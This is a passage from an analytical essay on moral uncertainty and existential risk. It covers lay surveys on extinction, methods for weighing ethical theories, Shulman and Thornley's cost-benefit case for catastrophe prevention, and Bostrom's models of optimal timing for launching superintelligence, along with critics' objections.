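Responses to the standard version support Cremer and Kemp, because people who work on existential risk, or care most about it, react very differently from everyone else. But the gap between them and the British public shrinks from 62 percentage points in the standard version to 18 in the utopia version, which suggests that much of the difference comes from what people expect of the future. The standard version didn't say whether the survivors would recover, so a participant who doubted they would could share Parfit's values and still give the opposite answer.

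The utopia result doesn't show that most people accept the total view. That version introduced several changes at once, including a warning that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so participants may have been thinking of those losses rather than of unborn people. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. In the same survey, 78% said human extinction would be bad.

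Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that, in each of two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% of participants thought extinction within a century would be bad and fewer than 10% thought it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die.

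In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. The median participant thought 11% of the world's income should go to it and that 2% already did. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. These answers support the claim that extinction risk is neglected, but give little support to the claim that it should rank above other issues. They also show that asking about one issue on its own, as the first survey question did, can be misleading.

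Participants thought extinction was likely enough to worry about. The median estimate of its probability this century was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants. The median American said the probability would have to be 30% for extinction to become the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. Asking Americans first about a risk to a city of a million people cut the required probability from 20% to 9.5%, but had no significant effect on how they divided resources between extinction and other issues. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value had no effect on their priorities either.

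It is therefore hard to predict what a citizens' assembly would decide. Reminding people about the long-term future doubled the share of British and American participants who agreed with Parfit, so deliberation might move the public towards longtermism. But the training results suggest deliberation might not change what people want to fund. Both sets of studies mostly used short online surveys, which are a poor substitute for several days of discussion. Also, 143 people from China and a few thousand from Britain and the United States do not represent the world's population.

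Philosophers also disagree about which ethical theory is right. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In the larger 2020 PhilPapers survey, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 32% towards deontology and 37% towards virtue ethics. The total view is only one form of consequentialism, so its share must be smaller. But no theory has majority support among philosophers, so replacing the total view with another single theory would not make the field representative.

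### Agreement for different reasons

People do not need to share a moral theory to support the same policy. Ord tries to show this for existential risk with his five grounds, and the reasons Coleman's participants gave also suggest it. Cremer and Kemp accept that there is a strong case for concern about extinction under many moral theories, but deny that many of these theories support strong longtermism or a duty to fill the universe with happy beings.

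A much more modest concern for the future may be enough for many decisions. Suppose someone has no interest in enhancement or space, and hopes only that 8 billion ordinary people will live on Earth for another 100,000 years. That would be about 10 trillion lives of 80 years. If she gives each of them 1% of the weight of a present life, together they count for as much as 100 billion present lives, more than twelve times the number of people alive now. She would agree with a total utilitarian about most proposals to prevent a nuclear war.

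Such agreement is strongest on whether extinction is bad and weakest on how much to give up to prevent it. It also covers only part of what the field calls existential risk. The same person would not see a permanent end to technological progress as catastrophic if people stayed safe and happy. When people with different theories want different things, they need some way to weigh those theories.

### Weighing several views

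One method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. We estimate how good each option is according to each moral theory, multiply by our confidence in that theory, and add up the results. This treats uncertainty about ethics the same way expected value treats uncertainty about facts.

Suppose a donor has $100 million and three possible uses for it: AI safety, malaria bednets, and compensation for victims of injustice. She has 10% confidence in the total view, 50% in a view on which only people alive now count, and 40% in a view on which justice comes first. The table shows the value of spending $1 million on each use under each view, in units of one life saved. The figures for AI and bednets follow Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, with 10¹⁴ future people for the total view, and those for compensation are invented.

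| View | Confidence | AI safety | Bednets | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 10% | 1,000,000 | 250 | 100 |
| Only present people count | 50% | 80 | 250 | 100 |
| Justice first | 40% | 80 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 100,072 | 250 | 460 |

All the donor's money goes to AI safety, although she is 90% confident in views that rank it last or joint last. It would all still go there if her confidence in the total view fell to one in 2,000. Cremer and Kemp also object that existing methods tend to let the total view outweigh the others once future populations are large.

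The result depends on the assumption that all three views measure value in the same units. If we instead rescale each view so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0, bednets get about 0.57, compensation 0.46 and AI safety 0.10. Rescaling prevents one view from dominating the result just because its numbers are larger. But it also gives a view on which trillions of lives are at stake no more influence than one on which the choice hardly matters. Philosophers have not agreed on how to compare units across theories.

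A donor can avoid comparing the stakes across ethical views by dividing her budget in proportion to her confidence in each view. She would then spend $10 million on AI safety, $50 million on bednets and $40 million on compensation. The total view would no longer determine the whole allocation, however large the future might be.

Bostrom proposed a more flexible version in 2009, the moral parliament. In this imaginary parliament, each theory has delegates in proportion to our confidence in the theory, and the delegates bargain and vote. With ordinary majority voting, the delegates of the two larger views could agree to ignore the total view. Bostrom therefore asked us to imagine that the delegates believe each proposal's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which gives even a small group something to bargain with.

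Bargaining can leave every view better off than a fixed division. Suppose the parliament can also fund vaccines, which are worth 300,000 lives per $1 million on the total view and 240 on the other two. The delegates for present people could move their $50 million from bednets to vaccines, which they would count as a loss of 500 lives. In return, the total view's delegates could move $5 million from AI safety to bednets, which is worth 850 lives on the other two views. Those two views would each gain 350 lives on balance, and the total view would gain about 10 million (about 15 million from the first move, minus about 5 million from the second).

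The parliament has no rule for who should decide how many delegates each theory gets. If a donor assigns seats by her own confidence in each theory, the method may help her act reasonably, but a community of longtermists would still give longtermism most of the seats. Assigning seats by how many people in the world hold each view would make the parliament more representative, but would also give popular mistakes more influence. Bargaining is also difficult for theories with absolute prohibitions, since a delegate who thinks killing is always wrong can't accept some killing in exchange for something else.

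### Keeping options open

Another response to moral uncertainty is to postpone the most important choices. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom suggested that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, and that we should therefore preserve our ability to find out and to steer the future accordingly. Extinction would permanently remove that ability. Ord similarly proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level and then undertake a "Long Reflection" on what it wants to achieve.

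Cremer and Kemp object that we can't wait until our potential is safe to work out what it is. If an existential risk is a threat to our potential, we need to know what that potential is before we can tell whether it is safe. They admit that almost everybody would want to avoid some outcomes, possibly including extinction. The argument from keeping options open therefore works for a short list of catastrophes that are bad on nearly all views, even if we haven't settled what an ideal future would be.

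It also assumes that later generations will use their options well. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, so that its expected value is 0. If people could always recognise a bad future and turn it into one worth 0, the expected value of survival would rise to 50. If they managed this in only a fifth of the bad cases, it would rise to 10. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, because a future is most likely to be terrible when the people in power, as in a cruel dictatorship, don't care about the victims or have stopped anyone else from objecting.

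Postponement is also not neutral between the views people hold now. A transhumanist and someone who fears for human nature could agree to suspend research on radical enhancement for two centuries while humanity reflects. Later generations could still choose either way, but everyone who agreed to the delay would die unenhanced.

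## What the interests of people alive today support (from 2023)

Nearly everyone alive today will die of disease or old age if no catastrophe kills them first. Preventing nuclear wars and engineered pandemics clearly serves their interests, because neither could lengthen anyone's life, but advanced AI might lead to a cure for ageing. A government that cared only about its present citizens could therefore spend heavily on security and still accept a considerable risk of extinction from AI.

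### The value of a safer decade

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue for reducing catastrophic risk without giving any weight to future generations. The chapter dates from 2023 and appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. As there are fewer than nine billion people, each has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such an event. An American's risk of dying this way in the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

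American agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

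Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a population of 330 million Americans, that reduction would save about 181,500 lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Even if the government paid the full cost at the start and the whole benefit came ten years later, the benefit would be worth $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year. About 80% of it would go to Americans already alive.

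The 0.1-point figure is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds that fit our evidence. On the same cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, which leaves a little room for error. Their best guess is 0.5 points. Combined with the main value of a statistical life and a 3% discount rate, that figure makes the benefits more than 20 times the costs.

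Some parts of the programme don't depend on forecasts of unprecedented disasters. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance each year, reducing the chance to 0.8% is worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk but at most $10 billion of the programme's cost. At the cautious values, that $10 billion is worth spending if it removes about one 700th of the decade's AI risk. A larger programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth about $680 billion to Americans. These estimates are less reliable for larger risk reductions, because the value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks. At $11.8 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $118,000 to each person, which is more than many people have. The proposed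 programme costs much less, about $1,200 per American, and reduces each one's risk of death by about one in 1,800.

### Whether longtermism asks too much of voters

Shulman and Thornley think the usual longtermist argument "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, almost any reduction in existential risk justifies almost any sacrifice by people alive today. A government acting on that premise might pay scientists large salaries to stay out of slightly dangerous fields, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. To afford this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would soon remove it.

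They also claim that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The most effective measures are cheap enough to pass a cost-benefit test, and later measures add less because earlier ones have already removed some of the risk. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and wastewater monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

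A refuge for a few thousand survivors could prevent extinction, but it would save too few people alive today to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral concern. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion annually. They want longtermists to try to persuade citizens to support more spending, and not to press governments to spend more than citizens want.

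Ord replied that longtermism does not have to demand too much. Believing that people matter equally whenever they live no more requires unlimited sacrifice than believing that they matter equally wherever they live. A longtermist can accept limits on what a government may take from its citizens and care whether a policy is feasible. He noted that *The Precipice* recommends raising spending on reducing existential risk at least a hundredfold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, with 1% of world output as a possible longer-term target.

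Thornley and Shulman object that governments can't use such arguments to set a budget, because the arguments don't establish how much risk reduction $1 billion has to buy. This complaint is fair, since Ord's limits explain why a longtermist government might stop spending but not at what point. Cost-benefit analysis can identify that point, but the claim that it would achieve "almost as much" rests on general reasoning about diminishing returns. If the only effective measure were an expensive one, such as a long delay in AI development, a cost-benefit policy and a longtermist policy could leave very different amounts of risk.

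### How longer lives raise the tolerable risk

Very cautious regulation might also cause people to miss out on cures for diseases, a drawback that Shulman and Thornley mention only briefly. Economists have studied when the benefits of a dangerous technology justify using it. Charles Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, as Bostrom summarises it, considers a utilitarian planner who must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer.

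A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose the AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year, and that both effects end when the planner switches it off. Each additional year raises all later income by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing all later welfare. The planner should stop once a year of life is worth ten times the year's income. Suppose it is now worth six times the year's income. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, the planner runs the AI for about 40 years, with a total extinction risk of about one in three. Now suppose instead that welfare equals 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is income as a multiple of today's, so welfare can never exceed 7. The planner then stops in under five years, with a total extinction risk of about 5%.

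If AI also lowers mortality, Jones's planner will accept a much higher total risk. Money can't easily make up for death, and makes up for it less well as people grow richer, but extra years of life are the same kind of good that a catastrophe takes away. If AI would double a person's remaining life from 40 years to 80, and she cares only about living as long as possible, not about income, she should accept any single risk of death below 50%.

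### Forty years against 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom applies this reasoning to superintelligence that might stop ageing. The paper is about the benefits to people alive today. In 2003 he had wanted both these benefits and security. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

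The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that mortality rate for ever would live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has probability *x* of killing everyone and otherwise gives people this mortality rate, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

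If superintelligence improved medicine without stopping ageing, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33%. Improvements in quality of life would raise it further, to 67% if each of those 60 years were twice as good as a year now.

The 97% figure is the level of risk at which a launch stops increasing life expectancy, and Bostrom said it does not mean that such a risk is acceptable. The model ignores how the benefits are distributed and whether people value their thousandth year as much as their next one. The comparison also leaves out the option of waiting, which could make the launch much safer.

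### How long to wait

Bostrom next assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year, while people continue to die at the present rate. The delay that maximises the life expectancy of people alive now is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

- *t* is the best delay in years, or zero if the formula gives a negative number.
- *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe from launching now.
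- *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers that risk. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to *r* = 0.105.
- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch.

Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people lose their chance to benefit. At first the gain in safety may outweigh this loss, but the gain shrinks as the remaining risk falls. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

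Suppose that the risk of the launch killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, that 2.5% of people die each year before launch, and that those who reach a successful launch live another 1,400 years on average. The best delay is then about 9 years, when the risk is still 19%.

If only the survival of civilisation matters, ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting, since new people replace those who die. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year until a successful launch removes them, the best delay is then about 38 years.

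| Launch | Catastrophe risk at launch | Present people who die before launch | Life expectancy of present people | Chance that civilisation survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 0% | 700 years | 50% |
| After 9.4 years | 19% | 21% | 910 years | 81% |
| After 38 years | 0.9% | 61% | 560 years | 95% |

Both delays give civilisation a much better chance of survival than launching now, but the longer one is worse for people alive today. Waiting the extra 29 years raises civilisation's chance of survival by 14 percentage points but shortens the average present person's expected life by about 350 years. A total utilitarian, who could accept millions of years of delay to reduce the risk by one percentage point, would choose the longer delay.

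Bostrom left the analysis from an impersonal view for later work, which he said "might never get done". Some critics thought the omission made the paper misleading. He replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thought its implications were still worth knowing, because it could be part of a more plausible view or have delegates in a moral parliament. He had also examined the implications of the impersonal view in several earlier papers. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but readers who put even moderate weight on future generations can't adopt the paper's dates.

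### Discounting, better lives and caution

In Bostrom's model, the longest delays are optimal when safety improves slowly but steadily, because very slow progress gives little reason to wait and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. With a 50% initial risk, it is best to launch immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year, and to wait 3.9 years if it falls by 50% a year. Nobody knows which rate is realistic, or whether it would stay constant.

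The next table uses Bostrom's results to show how other assumptions change the best delay when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years |
| Later years count 3% less for each year that passes | 11.3 years |
| The same discount, and life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| The same discount and quality, and extra life has diminishing value | 8.4 years |

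In the second row, discounting favours waiting because it shrinks the benefit of living for centuries. But if life after launch is much better than life now, an impatient person wants it sooner, so discounting can shorten the delay. Further improvements to life after launch have a limited effect. Once it is far better than life now, the main concern is surviving to reach it, and launching too early threatens that as much as waiting too long.

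These adjustments change the delay by only a few years but have a much larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. At a 3% discount rate, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 are worth about 18. This lowers the break-even risk from 97% to about 44%, or to about 72% if life after launch is twice as good. The 97% figure therefore holds only if people care about their lives in the year 3000 almost as much as about next year.

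Bostrom gives additional years of life diminishing value because few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. His medium setting makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a figure he takes from studies of health choices. Someone with this preference would refuse the coin flip, but accept it if heads multiplied her remaining life by 2.6. Without discounting, she would also accept a 93% risk of death for a chance at 1,400 years of life instead of 40. The studies were about ordinary lifespans, so applying their results to a life of 1,400 years is a large extrapolation.

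### Pausing near the end

Safety work may also progress unevenly. Until someone builds artificial general intelligence, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they can examine the real one, Bostrom expects rapid progress for perhaps weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to reach artificial general intelligence quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Speeding up the earlier development can even be worthwhile, because the period of rapid safety progress then starts sooner.

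He also models safety tests. The chance that a system fails each test equals its risk of causing catastrophe, so a very risky system will probably fail repeatedly. Developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of choosing a date in advance. The tests are much worse at separating moderate risks. A system with a constant 10% risk passes three tests in a row 73% of the time, and one with a constant 20% risk does so 51% of the time. Testing helps only if developers are willing to delay a launch when the results are bad.

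Bostrom warns that a pause might push development into less careful countries or secret military programmes, become permanent, or let computing hardware improve so much that progress afterwards is dangerously sudden. He thinks the least risky kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead for extra precautions, because it ends when a competitor catches up. This limit may also make the pause too short. If the lead is three months and the model recommends two years, someone has to persuade or compel the competitors to stop as well.

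### Who counts as worse off

The best delay differs between people. In the illustration with a 50% initial risk, someone with eight years left to live should want superintelligence launched at once, because the risk is already below her threshold of 54%. Someone with 70 years left should want to wait about 14 years. Bostrom points out that poor and sick people also have less to lose and may be unable to wait. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the interests of the worse off, would therefore favour an earlier launch than the average person does.

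This depends on how age affects who counts as worse off. Bostrom rejects the idea that a person is better off just for having already lived longer. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. He prefers to count either the years people have left or the total length of their lives. Counting the years left favours the old, and so favours haste. Counting total length also favours haste in rich countries, where children can expect to live longer than their grandparents.

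Someone who thinks a life is complete at about seventy would want a much longer delay, because a failed launch would deprive the young of a full life, which the old have already had. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to keep living, but it is little evidence of how valuable a nine-hundredth year would be.

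Bostrom's argument also depends on identifying the worse off by their prospects if nobody builds superintelligence. Judged by how their lives actually turn out, a child who dies at five in a failed launch is worse off than almost anyone who dies of old age during a delay. A prioritarian who judges by outcomes could therefore favour waiting.

### Consent and what people want

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they risk everyone's lives. Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes the omission more noticeable, because a surgeon needs a patient's permission even for an operation that would increase the patient's life expectancy.

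Haggstrom also doubts that the models describe what people want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender of the models could say that people misunderstand their own interests, and Bostrom notes that stated preferences may differ from interests for this and other reasons. Haggstrom considers acting on that argument paternalistic, and especially bad when it exposes everybody to a large risk of death.

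Bostrom's general reply to such criticism is that his analysis leaves out too much to support any particular policy by itself. This does not answer the point about consent, which is a condition on acting and not another benefit or harm to add to the model. A supporter of an early launch could say that people who never agreed to a delay would also die because of it, but most people think a doctor who operates on an unwilling patient does something worse than one who respects her refusal, even if she then dies of the disease.

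A majority vote would not fully solve the problem either. If 60% of the world's population agreed to a launch, 3.2 billion people would still face a risk they hadn't accepted. Young children, who have the most years to lose, could not vote.

### Unequal benefits and outcomes worse than death

In the models, everyone who survives a successful launch gets the same longer life. If the treatment instead reached only one person in ten, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the average break-even risk would still be 77%. But the nine in ten who got nothing would lose life expectancy at any risk above zero. Bostrom says that questions about which countries or individuals benefit most fall outside the paper's scope.

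One reader developed this point by replacing the 97% chance that everyone dies with a certainty that 97% of people die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The two cases are equivalent in the simplest model because each person's life expectancy is the same in both. Almost everybody would refuse to kill 97% of humanity to benefit the rest. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the original gamble worse, because it will probably leave nobody to have descendants.

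Bostrom answered that there may be moral reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting a technology develop, even if the expected results are the same. He added that the lottery produces extremely unequal lives, which some people consider bad in itself. Both differences are real, but the inequality only makes the reader's lottery worse than the original gamble in one respect, and doesn't show that the gamble is acceptable. The distinction between killing people and letting a technology develop weakens if the developers know that a launch will probably kill everyone.

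Other readers objected that death isn't the worst possible outcome. A few people might control a superintelligence and use it to keep everyone else in servitude, possibly for a very long time if it also stopped ageing. If a year of such a life is as bad as an ordinary year is good, a launch with a 10% chance of 1,400 years of servitude carries an expected loss equivalent to 140 good years, more than three times the 40 years that most people would otherwise have.

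### Caring about descendants

Many old people care more about their grandchildren's future than their own, so they might want a longer delay than would be best for themselves. Bostrom replies that young people also care about parents and grandparents who may not survive a delay. He thinks the two effects roughly cancel out, at least when everyone concerned is already alive.

People may also want their families, their culture or humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died. No matching wish among the young cancels this one. Haggstrom says he has this concern and that the models leave it out. Bostrom acknowledges such preferences but thinks they belong in the impersonal analysis. He also observes that governments spend far more on present citizens than on later generations. That may show the concern is weak, but even a weak concern can matter here.

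One reader suggested testing this by supposing that people would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the illustration, this lets them wait almost 20 years instead of 9, which cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. The sacrifice allows such a long delay because life expectancy changes little when the launch date is near the date that maximises it.

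### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for haste also assumes that people will go on dying at about the present rate until the launch. Some readers complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to slow ageing without superintelligence, although he says that such progress could push the best launch date back considerably. For example, he says that if we learned that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years. Most people could expect to be alive at the end, and fewer would die during the wait than die in ten years at the present rate.

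Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, and that expensive treatments might take a long time to reach most of the world. He hopes AI short of superintelligence could speed up longevity research, which he considers another reason for any pause to come late. Readers also mentioned cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve enough of a person, but very few people have signed up.

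He did model a sudden fall in mortality before launch, and found that it lengthens the best pause only moderately at a 3% discount rate but much more at 1.5%. The effect is larger still without discounting. If medicine immediately cut the yearly death rate in the illustration from 2.5% to 0.25%, people who care only about themselves should wait about 32 years instead of 9. That is almost as long as the 38 years recommended for someone who cares only about whether civilisation survives.
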